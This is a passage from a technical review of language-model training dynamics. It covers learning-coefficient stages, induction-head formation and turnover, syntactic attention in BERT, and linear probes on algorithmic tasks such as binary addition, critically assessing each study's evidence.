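The theory defines λ only at a minimum of the loss, and a model in the middle of training is usually not at one. Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable estimates anyway, but they call the reason for this stability an open problem. They put a stage boundary wherever the λ curve levels off. The positions of these boundaries depend on the checkpoint spacing, the smoothing and how flat the curve must be to count as level.

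| Stage | Last step | Tokens so far | Change in loss | Loss change per 1,000 steps | Change in λ | What develops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 900 | 0.09 billion | −2.33 | −2.59 | +26.4 | Pairs of tokens |
| LM2 | 6,500 | 0.67 billion | −1.22 | −0.22 | +22.5 | Common longer sequences, use of position |
| LM3 | 8,500 | 0.87 billion | −0.18 | −0.09 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads |
| LM4 | 17,000 | 1.74 billion | −0.40 | −0.05 | +8.62 | Induction heads, in-context learning |
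| LM5 | 50,000 | 5.12 billion | −0.34 | −0.01 | +1.77 | Nothing identified |

In stage LM1, the model learns which token tends to follow which. Its predictions come closest to the pair frequencies in the training data around the end of this stage, when they are within 0.3 nats of the best possible score.

**LM2.** The model starts to use word order. Setting its position vectors to zero makes almost no difference before step 900 but hurts its predictions afterwards. The model also gets much better at predicting common sequences of three or four tokens. Some first-layer heads begin to attend slightly more to the previous token. The heads that later become induction heads start to align their weights with those of first-layer heads, so that they can take those heads' output as input.

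During **LM3**, the two first-layer heads that end up in the induction circuit attend increasingly to the previous token, and this trend continues through LM4. The coefficient λ falls by 1.57, about as much as it would if three bowl-shaped directions went flat. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that interaction between heads may be involved, but they don't have an explanation.

**LM4.** The prefix-matching scores of two second-layer heads rise, and the in-context learning score improves with them.

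Previous-token heads begin to form about 2,000 steps before induction heads, a gap of about 20 analysed checkpoints. With the doubling checkpoint schedule Olsson and colleagues used for their large models, both onsets would have fallen between the checkpoints at 0.54 and 1.07 billion tokens and looked simultaneous.

It makes sense that previous-token heads form before induction is possible, because they let the model predict from two tokens instead of one, which helps with common three-token sequences. Hoogland and colleagues think these heads may contribute to predicting such sequences in LM2. If so, part of the induction circuit formed because it was useful for something other than induction.

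The changes in the weights start even earlier, near step 900, before attention patterns or outputs show any sign of induction. At first, the future induction heads connect to first-layer heads in general, and their links to heads other than the previous-token heads weaken only later. So someone watching the run at step 2,000 could not have told from these connections that induction was coming.

Hoogland and colleagues repeated the run with five seeds, which changed both the initial weights and the order of the data, and the λ curve showed LM1 to LM4 every time. That comparison covers the loss and λ, while the dates for individual heads come from the main run. Their appendix describes the prefix-matching score as attention from the second A to the first A, but a head with that pattern finds duplicates instead of doing induction. The description is probably a wording error, since the test sequences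 place a token B after the first A, which the score as described would never use.

On average, the loss falls more slowly in each successive stage, so a bump can only be a brief event within a stage. Hoogland and colleagues report a noticeable bump after the dip in λ. The loss of their one-layer model also has a bump, after λ dips between steps 400 and 900. At that point, the one-layer model is moving from token pairs to longer common sequences, and it forms no induction circuit. Olsson and colleagues saw no bump in their one-layer model. The difference may be related to vocabulary size, since Hoogland and colleagues suspect that their small vocabulary of 5,000 tokens makes the plateau at the end of LM1 more prominent. A bump in the overall loss is not enough to show that induction heads are forming.

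### The heads that do induction change

The studies so far treat the formation of induction heads as an event at a specific point in training. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) tested every head separately at eight to ten checkpoints in each of three public models and found that early induction heads often stop acting as induction heads later. Two of the models, Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, are ordinary transformers. The third, OLMoE 1B-7B, is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token.

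The test uses 2,000 sequences of random tokens in which a pair A B appears once and A appears again at the end. A head's selectivity is its attention from the final A to B, divided by its average attention to other positions. Xu counts a head as an induction head if its selectivity is at least 50.

| Tokens seen by the first checkpoint with… | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
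| three or more induction heads | 6 billion | 23 billion | 20 billion |
| two thirds of the final induction heads | 6 billion | 10 billion | 41 billion |
| all of the final induction heads | 80 billion | 3,048 billion | 1,677 billion |
| End of training | 300 billion | 3,048 billion | 5,117 billion |

Several of these dates mainly reflect which checkpoints exist. The earliest public OLMoE checkpoint is at 20 billion tokens, so its induction heads could have formed at any time before that. In Pythia, the main series jumps from 1.1 to 6.3 billion tokens, but a separate check at step 1,000, or about 2.1 billion tokens, already found a head with a selectivity of 125. Pythia's first induction head therefore formed about as early as those in the models of Olsson and colleagues. Xu did not track the training loss, so the study cannot show whether any of these dates coincides with a bump.

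Xu compared the first set of induction heads in each model with the final set by dividing the number of heads that appear in both sets by the number that appear in at least one. The overlap is 0.33 for Pythia, 0.33 for OLMo and 0.29 for OLMoE. With other selectivity cut-offs between 30 and 100, it stays between 0.2 and 0.5. The final sets contain only three or four heads, so a change in one head can shift these ratios considerably. OLMo's low overlap comes from heads that joined the set late. In the other two models, strong early heads also dropped out of the set. OLMoE's two best early heads fell from selectivities of 165 and 156 to 3 and 1, while another of its heads rose from 25 to 165.

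A head that stops attending to B might still help with induction in some other way. To check, Xu removed groups of heads and measured how often the model's top prediction was B.

| Heads removed | Change in accuracy at formation (points) | Change at the end of training (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: early heads that later faded | −10.2 | +0.3 |
| Pythia: final induction heads | not given | −3.8 |
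| OLMoE: early heads that later faded | −10.3 | −4.0 |
| OLMoE: heads that joined late | −1.7 | −4.3 |

By the end of training, removing Pythia's faded heads does no more damage than removing random heads from the same layers. All of them had become attention sinks, heads that put most of their attention on the first token whatever the text. OLMoE's faded heads still matter as a group. Removing one that became a sink has almost no effect by itself (−0.3 points). Another now attends from the current token to its earlier occurrence, and removing it causes a 3.1-point drop. Xu also found a head in OLMoE that had attended to duplicates throughout training and never passed the induction test. Removing it causes a 3.2-point drop, compared with about 0.5 for random heads.

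Xu interprets finding the duplicate as a step in induction. In the two-head circuit that Elhage and colleagues described, the induction head does the matching itself, without a separate step. OLMoE may use a different circuit, or these heads may help less directly. Either way, a test based on one attention pattern misses heads that the model depends on.

Xu concludes that the ability to do induction is stable while the heads responsible for it change. The ablation figures cast doubt on that stability. A model can lose 10 points of accuracy only if it scored at least 10% before ablation, so Pythia and OLMoE must both have scored above 10% at formation. Xu reports a baseline of about 4–5% at the end of training, so accuracy on this test at least halved. Accuracy on random tokens may be a poor guide to how well a mature model handles repetition in ordinary text, but the figures don't show a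 constant ability. The low baseline also makes the final results noisy, and each model was trained only once.

Xu also reports that the effective number of dimensions in a head's output gives an early sign of induction heads. In Pythia's strongest induction head, this number jumped from 2.6 to 27 between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens, while the head's selectivity was still below 1. It then fell to 13 before rising to 48. The same measure is high in heads with different functions, so an early rise shows at most that a head has begun to specialise.

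One formation date is therefore not enough. In OLMoE, several induction heads exist by 20 billion tokens, but the full final set is not present until 1,677 billion. A researcher who traces only the final heads back through training would miss the two strongest early ones. Explaining what lowered the loss at the bump requires looking at the heads active at that moment, whether or not they last. Olsson and colleagues similarly caution that a flat in-context learning score after the window doesn't mean that the mechanism stays the same. As the loss at the 50th token improves, keeping the same 0.4-nat gap probably gets harder and may require new mechanisms.

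### What the coincidence supports

The association is unlikely to be a coincidence, because it appears in models of many sizes, on two datasets, and again in the experiments of Hoogland and colleagues. They used a different vocabulary and kept the learning rate constant, so the sequence they found does not require a warm-up or one particular order of data. The "Mrs Potter" error also shows that at least some of the change in the window has the form induction would produce.

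Olsson and colleagues estimate that over 75% of the final in-context learning forms in the window, but they warn against crediting all of it to induction heads. Their main alternative explanation is that the window may be when a model first learns to use the output of one layer's heads in the next. Induction heads need this ability, but so would many other mechanisms that combine heads, so they could all appear at once.

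Suppose the in-context learning score rises by 0.25 nats. Induction heads might account for all of the rise, or they might account for 0.10 while other combinations of heads account for 0.15. If both form at the same time, the loss curve, the in-context learning curve and the prefix-matching scores look the same in either case. Comparison with the one-layer models can't separate the two explanations, because without a second layer neither induction heads nor the other combinations can form.

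Some of the evidence fits a common cause rather well. Hoogland and colleagues saw links between the layers strengthen long before induction heads appeared, and at first these links also involved heads outside the induction circuit. Olsson and colleagues noticed that the loss falls faster in large models before the window, but faster in small models after it. It isn't obvious why induction heads would cause this reversal. But the links between layers would also strengthen early if the model were simply starting to build the induction circuit.

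To help separate the two explanations, Olsson and colleagues also removed heads from saved checkpoints and gave some models an easier way to do induction from the start of training.

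## Observation: syntactic attention and the loss drop in BERT

BERT also goes through a loss transition, during which a different structure forms. Some attention heads specialise in particular grammatical relations, such as that between a verb and its object. Chen and colleagues call this syntactic attention structure (SAS). They tracked it alongside the loss and a test of the model's grammatical behaviour.

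The earlier paper *Probing Across Time* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) trained linear probes on about 62 checkpoints of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, to predict properties such as parts of speech and grammatical links between words. On average, 97% of the probes' improvement came in the first 20% of a run of one million steps. Factual and commonsense knowledge mostly took more than half the run. Grammar therefore becomes readable early, but these probes can't show whether it does so before a drop in the loss, because the checkpoints after step 12,800 are 20,000 steps apart. A transition lasting 10,000 steps could fall between two of them.

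### Reading a parse from attention

A dependency parse links each word to its parent, the word it modifies or depends on. The main verb has no parent. The parse of "Small birds build ugly nests" has four links.

| Word | Parent | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Small | birds | adjective |
| birds | build | subject |
| ugly | nests | adjective |
| nests | build | object |

Chen and colleagues read a parse directly from the attention weights. For a given head, the predicted parent of word i is the word with the strongest attention link to it in either direction:

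predicted parent of i = argmax over j of max(αᵢⱼ, αⱼᵢ)

Here αᵢⱼ is the attention from word i to word j. Suppose "nests" puts 0.3 of its attention on "build" and 0.5 on "ugly", while "build" puts 0.7 on "nests" and "ugly" puts 0.4 on "nests". The link with "build" scores 0.7 and the link with "ugly" scores 0.5, so the prediction is "build", which is correct. When BERT splits a word into several tokens, Chen and colleagues add up the attention going to those tokens and average the attention coming from them.

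For each relation, they use whichever of the 144 heads finds the most parents. The unlabeled attachment score (UAS) is the share of all parents that these heads find, measured on 1,000 documents from the *Wall Street Journal*. If the heads for adjectives and subjects find the correct parents in the example sentence and the head for objects does not, the sentence scores 3 out of 4.

A high UAS doesn't mean that BERT can distinguish a subject from an object, because the researchers supply the relation labels that decide which head to read. Many parents can also be found from word order alone. In the example sentence, a rule that always picks the next word finds 3 of the 4. Chen and colleagues found that the nearest words receive most of the attention in ordinary BERT, so part of a rise in UAS could come from heads that have only learned to attend to neighbours. A score is clear evidence of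 grammar only if it is higher than that of the best fixed-position rule.

### Testing grammar with sentence pairs

BLiMP, the grammar benchmark, consists of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, and each set tests one aspect of English. In one pair, "These patients do respect themselves" is acceptable and "These patients do respect himself" is not. To score a sentence with BERT, Chen and colleagues mask each token in turn and add up the log-probabilities that the model gives to the hidden tokens:

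PLL(x) = Σᵢ log P(xᵢ | all the other tokens of x)

This sum is the pseudo-log-likelihood. The model gets a pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher score, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy. The test measures the model's behaviour, without using attention weights or a trained probe. The loss also measures behaviour, but on ordinary text, where grammar is only one of many things that help to predict a word.

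### Two onsets within one loss drop

Chen and colleagues trained the 12-layer BERT-base on books and English Wikipedia, using three random seeds. Each step used 256 passages of 512 tokens. They analysed only the first 300,000 steps, the part of training that stayed numerically stable for all three seeds.

In every run, the loss falls steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. UAS rises sharply as this drop begins, and almost all of the SAS forms within a brief window. Chen and colleagues call the break in the UAS curve the structure onset. UAS then levels off, more steadily in some runs than in others, while the loss keeps falling steeply. During this second part of the drop, BLiMP accuracy starts to rise sharply, and they call this break the capabilities onset. They date both onsets with their break formula.

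**Structure and loss change together.** Chen and colleagues give the loss drop only as a range of steps, so we have no measurement of whether UAS rises before the loss falls. The loss also keeps falling after UAS levels off, so further growth in UAS can't explain the later part of the drop. During that part, BERT may have been learning to use the heads it already had, or something else.

Structure changes before BLiMP accuracy, but both onsets fall within the loss drop, so they are at most about 10,000 steps apart. The way BLiMP is scored could account for some of that gap. Chen and colleagues found that the jumps stayed sharp with continuous scores and other time axes, but a continuous score can still respond late. Their replacement for BLiMP accuracy, the relative probability of the correct sentence, is already above 0.99 when that sentence's log-probability is 5 higher than the incorrect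 one's. Plotting the difference in log-probability would show more clearly whether grammar had begun to improve by the structure onset.

Other abilities improved without this delay. At the structure onset, BERT's performance jumped on most tasks in GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks on which researchers test a model after a little further training. Its ability to predict a masked word from a short fragment of text also jumped then, for every fragment length tested. Accuracy on some BLiMP sets fell at the structure onset. The delay between structure and ability therefore appears in the average BLiMP score but not in every ability.

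Chen and colleagues think the grammatical ability depends on the structure. They compare this to chess, where a language model can't reliably find a checkmate before it can produce legal moves. The order of the onsets fits this, but the evidence is less specific than the "Mrs Potter" error that pointed to induction. Better predictions from short fragments could come from grammar or from knowing common phrases.

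### A temporary rise in complexity

The vectors in BERT-base have 768 coordinates, but they may lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions. Chen and colleagues estimated this smaller number, the intrinsic dimension, with a method called TwoNN, which compares each point's distances to its two nearest neighbours. If points are spread evenly in d dimensions, the share whose second neighbour is more than m times as far away as the first is

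m^(−d)

For m = 1.5, that is 44% of points in two dimensions but 1.7% in ten dimensions. The more often the two distances are nearly equal, the higher the estimated dimension.

The intrinsic dimension falls steeply just before the structure onset, rises between the two onsets and then declines for the rest of the analysed run. Chen and colleagues call the rise a memorisation phase, following a theory in which networks first take in information and later compress it. But intrinsic dimension doesn't measure whether BERT remembers its training text. Chen and colleagues also computed it only from the vector at the marker that opens each input, which may not reflect how BERT represents the words that UAS covers.

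The squared size of the loss gradient rises sharply while SAS forms, then starts to fall at the capabilities onset. This is weak evidence for a separate phase, because a large gradient helps make the loss fall quickly. The size of the output layer's weights grows throughout training and starts growing faster at the capabilities onset. The intrinsic dimension starts rising at about the first onset and stops at about the second. It is a more useful check than the other two measures because it uses neither grammatical labels nor the loss.

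### Replications and exceptions

Chen and colleagues looked for the same sequence in the MultiBERTs, a public set of 25 BERT-base models trained from different seeds, five of which have intermediate checkpoints. In those five, UAS has levelled off by step 20,000, BLiMP accuracy also appears to have risen by then, and the loss falls much more slowly afterwards. The changes are therefore early and fast in these models too, and somewhat earlier than in Chen and colleagues' own runs. The checkpoints are too far apart to show which change came first.

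The closest later replication, *Attention Head Specialization* (Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026), used a smaller BERT with four layers of eight heads, trained repeatedly on fixed sets of 5,000, 20,000 or 60,000 passages. UAS rose abruptly as the loss dropped, but only when the set was large enough. On small sets, the model overfitted early instead, and more training did not make up for the lack of varied text. The largest set has only about 7.7 million tokens, which the model saw about 64 times in 15,000 steps.

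Chen and colleagues chose a head for each relation, but Catteau and colleagues computed UAS from a single head and direction of attention for all relations. When they scored the four most common relations separately, all four emerged at about the same dataset size. The size needed also depended on the learning rate, because they evaluated each model at the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. Their experiments confirm that UAS and the loss change together, but don't test the later rise in grammatical behaviour because they did not include BLiMP.

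The loss drop itself isn't limited to English. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026), a study of gender bias in a Dutch BERT, reports that validation loss fell suddenly between epochs 16 and 20 of 100.

Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, tested the later step in next-token models. They measured UAS in the public Pythia models and in small GPT-2 models they trained. Sudden rises in UAS came before improvements on BLiMP, as in BERT. They dated each change to the first checkpoint where the score passed a set threshold. This rule is less sensitive to small fluctuations than the break formula, but it makes the apparent lead of UAS over BLiMP depend on the two thresholds chosen.

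BERT's loss drop occurs between about 2.6 and 3.9 billion training tokens, inside the window in which Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form. The match is probably a coincidence of training settings. Aoyama and Wilcox found that the timing of induction heads depends on the number of weight updates as well as the number of tokens. They place the transition near 2 billion tokens for Pythia but near 64 million for their GPT-2 models, which they trained with much smaller batches.

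Grammar can also improve without any visible loss transition. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) trained next-token models with 35 to 130 million parameters and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. The training loss fell smoothly, while accuracy on different BLiMP sets improved at different times. The difference in log-probability between the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in each pair generally grew over the same steps as accuracy, so accuracy scoring alone doesn't explain these changes. Attention from the word being tested to the word that determines its form increased mainly in a few heads, and the strongest heads differed between grammatical rules.

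Muckatira and colleagues selected five BLiMP sets whose improvement they could date to within 2,000 steps, so we can't tell from their results how often grammar develops this way. But the results show that an average over 67 sets can combine changes that happen at different times. The capabilities onset in BERT may likewise be several smaller changes close together, although Chen and colleagues saw a clear improvement at that point on most of the sets.

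### The missing correlation across seeds

Chen and colleagues found no significant correlation between UAS and either BLiMP accuracy or test loss in the final scores of all 25 MultiBERTs. If SAS produces grammatical ability, one might expect finished models with more of it to do better on BLiMP. Aoyama and Wilcox take the lack of correlation to mean that the strength of syntactic attention doesn't explain a model's eventual grammatical ability.

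The reported statistics are odd. Chen and colleagues give R² values of −2821 for the loss and −317 for BLiMP, but a squared correlation can't be negative. A more general definition of R² can be, because it compares the errors of a set of predictions with the spread of the true values:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean)

Both figures are close to what this formula gives if one treats a model's loss, or its BLiMP score, as a direct prediction of its UAS. In the scatter plots, UAS is centred near 0.42, loss near 1.66 and BLiMP accuracy near 0.835. The squared differences from UAS are then about 1.54 for loss and 0.17 for BLiMP, a ratio of about 9 to 1, and the reported values have almost the same ratio. If the figures were calculated this way, they reflect the different scales of the scores and give no information about correlation. That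 leaves the scatter plots as evidence, and they show no clear trend.

Those plots are also a weak test. UAS ranges only from about 0.38 to 0.46, and BLiMP accuracy is about 0.83 or 0.84 in nearly every model, so there is very little difference in grammatical ability to explain. With 25 models, a correlation must exceed about 0.4 to be significant at the 5% level, so a modest correlation could go undetected.

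All 25 models presumably acquired SAS, so the comparison can't show what happens without it. BERT might need a certain amount of SAS to learn grammar and gain nothing from having more. The lack of correlation is evidence against using UAS to rank finished models by grammatical ability, but it is much weaker evidence about whether SAS mattered while the models were learning.

### Whether the heads carry the grammar

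UAS measures where heads attend, which is weak evidence of how information moves through the network. Chen and colleagues cite earlier studies that changed attention weights substantially without harming a model's performance. They also say SAS could be a side effect of training, or a leftover from an earlier stage when it was useful.

*Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (Timkey and Linzen, 2026) tested four heads in the smallest GPT-2 that attend from verbs to their subjects. Earlier researchers had identified these heads by checking that they found subjects more often than the best fixed-position rule did. The test sentences have a second noun between the subject and the verb. For example, "The flower by the bed is" can continue with "blooming", which fits the flower, or "made", which fits the bed. Timkey and Linzen forced all four heads to attend from the verb only to "bed". They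 then scored the predictions on a scale where 1 means the model behaves as if the flower were the only noun, and 0 means it behaves as if the bed were the only noun.

The average score fell from 0.94 to 0.72, so the model still favoured the true subject. To test whether these heads matter more than others, Timkey and Linzen also redirected random sets of four heads and resampled the results many times. The random heads had the larger effect in 12.3% of resamples when the effect was measured on the chosen word pairs, which is too often to conclude that the subject heads matter more. This fell to 3.5%, just under their 5% cut-off, when the effect was measured on all possible next words. The subject heads therefore have some influence, but the model can evidently identify the subject in other ways.

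This result covers one sentence type in a fully trained next-token model. GPT-2 has no public intermediate checkpoints, so Timkey and Linzen could not check whether the heads had mattered more earlier in training.

Pythia does have such checkpoints. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) used them in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* to study how models match a verb to a singular or plural subject. They tested ten seeds of the 410-million-parameter model and one run of the 1-billion-parameter model. An item counted as correct only if the model chose the right verb for both the singular and the plural version of a sentence. Up to step 512, every model scored below 2%. By step 2,000, the median across the ten seeds was 96.9%, and at the end of training it was 91.7%.

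Although the behaviour stayed fairly stable, the components behind it changed. Yao and colleagues replaced the activations of individual heads and measured the effect on the choice of verb. In the larger model, two heads controlled that choice early in training, and a different head did so later. Xu found similar turnover among induction heads. A head that matters during a transition can lose its role while the ability remains, which is another reason why attention in finished models may reveal little about how they learned grammar. A UAS curve may not show such a change, because it records the best heads' accuracy at each checkpoint but doesn't identify those heads.

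## Controlled tasks: what probes find before the loss falls

The school method for addition produces a carry at every column, so researchers can decide before training to look for carries, calculate the correct ones for every example, and fit a probe to them at each checkpoint. With BERT, they have to guess which structures to measure, because nobody can list the steps it should use to tell a subject from an object. The loss on addition is also easier to interpret than the loss on ordinary text because it covers a single skill, and a program can generate new examples throughout training, so the network can't succeed by memorising them. However, a network may solve the task in some other way. A probe for the textbook steps could then fail on a network that is making progress, or succeed on values that the network never uses.

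Two earlier studies of such tasks established the idea of "hidden progress" behind a flat curve. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) studied parity, where the answer depends on whether an odd number of certain input bits are 1. A measure they computed from the weights improved throughout training, even before performance did. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found something similar for modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Their networks first memorised the training examples and only much later got new ones right, so their flat curve was the test loss, not the training loss. Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* that neither study showed the network computing recognisable intermediate values before it improved, and they used linear probes to look for such values.

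### Quiet and loud features

Naidu and colleagues trained transformers on ten tasks: binary addition, binary multiplication, a two-stage majority vote, five graph problems, finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum, and choosing activities that don't overlap. They did 18,544 runs, each with a fixed compute budget, mostly between 10⁹ and 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations. No run used an example twice. For each budget, they tried many model sizes, batch sizes and learning rates and kept the run with the lowest validation loss.

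On six of the tasks, the loss barely improves over a wide range of budgets and then falls steeply. Individual runs show the same pattern of a plateau followed by a loss transition. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) also reports partial solutions during plateaus, including progress in attention on a moving-window-sum task.

In the addition task, the model reads two binary numbers with the lowest digit first and writes their sum in the same order. For example, 7 + 3 = 10 is written as 1110 + 1100 = 01010. Naidu and colleagues fit two probes at each answer digit zᵢ. One predicts the carry cᵢ that the model needs for the next digit, and the other predicts the first number's next digit, xᵢ₊₁.

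| Position i | xᵢ | yᵢ | Carry in | Answer digit zᵢ | Carry probe's target, cᵢ | First-operand probe's target, xᵢ₊₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | none |
| 5 | none | none | 0 | 0 | none | none |

At position 2, the model has just written a 1 and must produce the third digit. The digits to add are 1 and 0, and the carry is 1, so the answer is 0 with another carry. A model that represented the carry but neither input digit could do no better than chance, so the carry can become readable to a probe without lowering the loss. The last digit is an exception because it is the final carry.

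Each probe is a logistic regression trained on 10,000 examples the model had not seen. Naidu and colleagues fit one for every layer and position, kept the layer with the lowest training loss and tested its probe on 1,000 further examples. They also probed networks with random weights. This baseline is essential because a probe can do much better than chance before the network has learned anything, since the carry is the opposite of the current answer digit 75% of the time. In the example above, this holds at positions 1, 3 and 4 but not at position 2.

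They call a feature quiet if a probe can read it before the loss transition, and loud if it becomes readable during or after the transition.

| Task | Quiet features | Loud features |
|---|---|---|
| Addition and multiplication | the carry; the first number's next digit | |
| Breadth-first search of a graph | the queue of vertices found but not yet explored | the neighbours of each vertex |
| Largest-sum stretch | whether the previous number is negative | the largest sum of any stretch ending here |
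| Activity selection | | the start time that goes with a finish time |

(The first-operand digit appears in both of their groups, and their discussion mentions neighbours as a quiet feature although their results treat it as loud.)

For the quiet features, the structural measure changes before the loss falls. Most of the evidence comes from comparing separate runs with different budgets, but Naidu and colleagues found the same order within single runs. They date the start of the transition only as the point where the loss begins to fall, so it is uncertain how much earlier the structural measure changes.

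How much the loss changes while the features form varies between tasks. For the addition task, the loss is roughly constant before the transition. For multiplication and breadth-first search, it is already falling slowly, so the probes improve before the steep drop but after the loss has begun to fall. For addition, multiplication and the largest-sum task, the features become readable first at early positions, while the loss is averaged over the whole answer. If a model learned only the first digit of a 16-bit sum, its average loss over the 17 answer digits would fall by only 6%, so averaging may explain some of the probes' lead over the loss.

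In breadth-first search, the queue becomes readable at late positions first, possibly because it is easier to work out there. Once the search has reached every vertex, the queue contains exactly the vertices missing from the answer so far, and a network can find those without following any edges. Early positions are therefore a better test of whether the network has learned to search.

The largest-sum task shows a similar split between easy and hard features. The quiet feature is the sign of the previous number, which a single previous-token head could supply. The running sum, which the standard algorithm depends on, becomes readable only when the loss falls. The network may be assembling the algorithm piece by piece, or it may just copy simple facts about its input early in training, whether or not they become useful later.

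### What removing a quiet feature does

Naidu and colleagues applied a form of the amnesic probing described earlier to test whether the models use these features. They moved each activation to the nearest point on the probe's decision boundary, then compared the resulting damage with the average damage from removing 32 random directions.

| Task and input size | Feature removed | Change in accuracy relative to random directions (points) |
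|---|---|---|
| Addition, 16 bits | carry | −41.2 |
| Addition, 32 bits | carry | −50.4 |
| Addition, 64 bits | carry | −75.1 |
| Addition, 16 bits | first operand | 0.0 |
| Addition, 32 bits | first operand | −92.7 |
| Addition, 64 bits | first operand | −6.4 |
| Multiplication, 16 bits | carry | −20.3 |
| Multiplication, 16 bits | first operand | −0.05 |
| Largest-sum stretch, 64 numbers | sign of previous number | −4.1 |
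| Breadth-first search, 11 vertices | queue | −43.6 |

Carries appear to matter more in longer sums mostly because whole answers are scored. After the carry direction is removed, the models get 58.8%, 49.6% and 24.9% of whole answers right as the sums get longer. If errors were spread evenly over the digits, about 97%, 98% and 98% of single digits would be right, so the damage per digit would not grow with length.

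Those per-digit figures are also surprisingly high. A model with no information about carries would guess most digits, at a loss of about ln 2, or 0.69, per digit. The loss after ablation is only 0.03 to 0.05. The models therefore use the direction the probe found, but they retain most of their information about carries without it. Later layers could recompute the carry, or another direction could hold a copy. Random directions are also a fairly weak control, since most directions in a large residual stream contain little information. A direction fitted to some other readable property would be a stronger control.

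Removing the first-operand feature at 16 bits leaves accuracy at 100%. At 32 bits, removing it destroys the model's performance, and at 64 bits it has little effect. Input length can't easily explain this pattern, but the choice of layer might. If the most readable copy of a digit sits in a layer after the model has used the digit, removing that copy does nothing, even when the digit is essential to the task.

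Naidu and colleagues conclude that quiet features are causally related to the later drop in loss. But they ablated trained models at test time, so their results can't show that the carry information present on the plateau helped to end it. For many quiet features, the probe's loss rises again after the transition, though it stays below the random-weight baseline. The researchers suggest that the models may switch to another representation. If so, the direction they removed from the trained model may not be the one that formed on the plateau.

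### Answers that a probe can read before the model gives them

Billa probed for the answer itself on eight tasks: copying, reversing, comparing, parity, sorting, addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication. Each task had three levels of difficulty, and six transformers with 405,000 to 151 million parameters each trained on all 24 combinations at once. Billa counted a combination as learned when a model had at least 50% accuracy at three checkpoints in a row. By this rule, the models learned 142 of the 144 combinations of task, level and size.

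At the last checkpoint before a model learned a task, a probe on its final layer could usually predict the next answer token much more accurately than the model could produce whole answers. The difference in scoring can explain this gap for two-digit addition but not for sorting. For lists of five numbers, the probe on the smallest model predicts 98% of tokens correctly, which should give about 90% of whole answers, but the model gets 34%. The gap is nearly the same in the other four model sizes Billa probed.

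Even so, the sorting result need not mean that the model has a hidden algorithm missing only its last part. The model's output and the probe's are both linear functions of the final layer, so a probe that does better than the model has in effect retrained the output layer for one task. Each probe has to serve only one combination of task and level, whereas the model's output layer has to serve all 24. At least for sorting, the gap therefore shows that the final layer contains information that the output layer doesn't yet fully use.

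Billa's probes improve before accuracy does, but accuracy lags well behind the loss. Testing whether the probes also improve before the loss falls would require comparing them with the loss on the same task at much earlier checkpoints.

### A geometric signal that precedes only hard tasks

Billa's second measure, RankMe, is the effective number of dimensions mentioned earlier, and it needs no labels for what the network should compute. For 200 examples of a task, Billa collects the final-layer activations in a matrix and finds its singular values, which measure how far the activations spread in each of a set of perpendicular directions. After dividing them by their sum to get shares pᵢ, the formula is

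RankMe = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Two equal shares give a RankMe of exactly 2. Shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give 1.4, because the second direction contributes little.

RankMe falls sharply during the first 200 to 1,000 training steps and then recovers, for every task and model size. The fall is largest in the layers nearest the output. For modular arithmetic the lowest value is about 2 at all sizes, while for multiplication it is higher in larger models. Billa links the value of 2 to the fact that modular arithmetic can be laid out on a circle. But the models can't do modular arithmetic yet, so the low value may only mean that they respond to all the inputs in nearly the same way.

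Addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication are the hard tasks in this study, and the other five are easy. At the middle level of difficulty, RankMe reaches its minimum before the model learns each hard task, at all six model sizes and with all three random seeds. This order often doesn't hold for easy tasks because the models learn them during the collapse. Billa concludes that the geometric change is a precursor to learning when a task is hard for the model.

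This result depends heavily on how Billa defines hard tasks, which is based on when models learn them relative to the early changes in training. RankMe reaches its low point at about the same time for all tasks, within roughly the first thousand steps, and at the middle level the models learn the hard tasks between steps 2,600 and 6,900. Any event in the first thousand steps would precede all of them. Across all three levels, the low point comes first slightly less often, in 89% of cases for the 25- and 85-million-parameter models. The exception is probably single-digit multiplication, which these models learned by steps 900 and 500 and which counts as hard only because longer multiplications are hard.

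A useful precursor should also help predict which task the model will learn next. RankMe separates the hard group from the easy one but does no better than chance at ordering the tasks within a group. The other measures Billa tried do not strengthen the evidence for a precursor. In the smallest model, the largest curvature of the loss and the diversity of the gradients also change before the model learns each hard task, but both are noisy. The local learning coefficient peaks near step 400, also before any hard task is learned, but Billa does not count it as a precursor because it then declines continuously.

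The learning-rate schedule may contribute to the collapse. Billa's warm-up lasts 1,000 steps, about as long as the collapse. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, found the same early collapse in the OLMo and Pythia models, where it also coincided with the warm-up. In their models, the number of dimensions then grows while the models learn common short phrases, and later shrinks again. They also reproduced the sequence in a simple linear model with fewer dimensions than classes, trained on data in which some classes were more common than others. A collapse that occurs in such different settings is more likely a general feature of early training than a sign of one particular skill.

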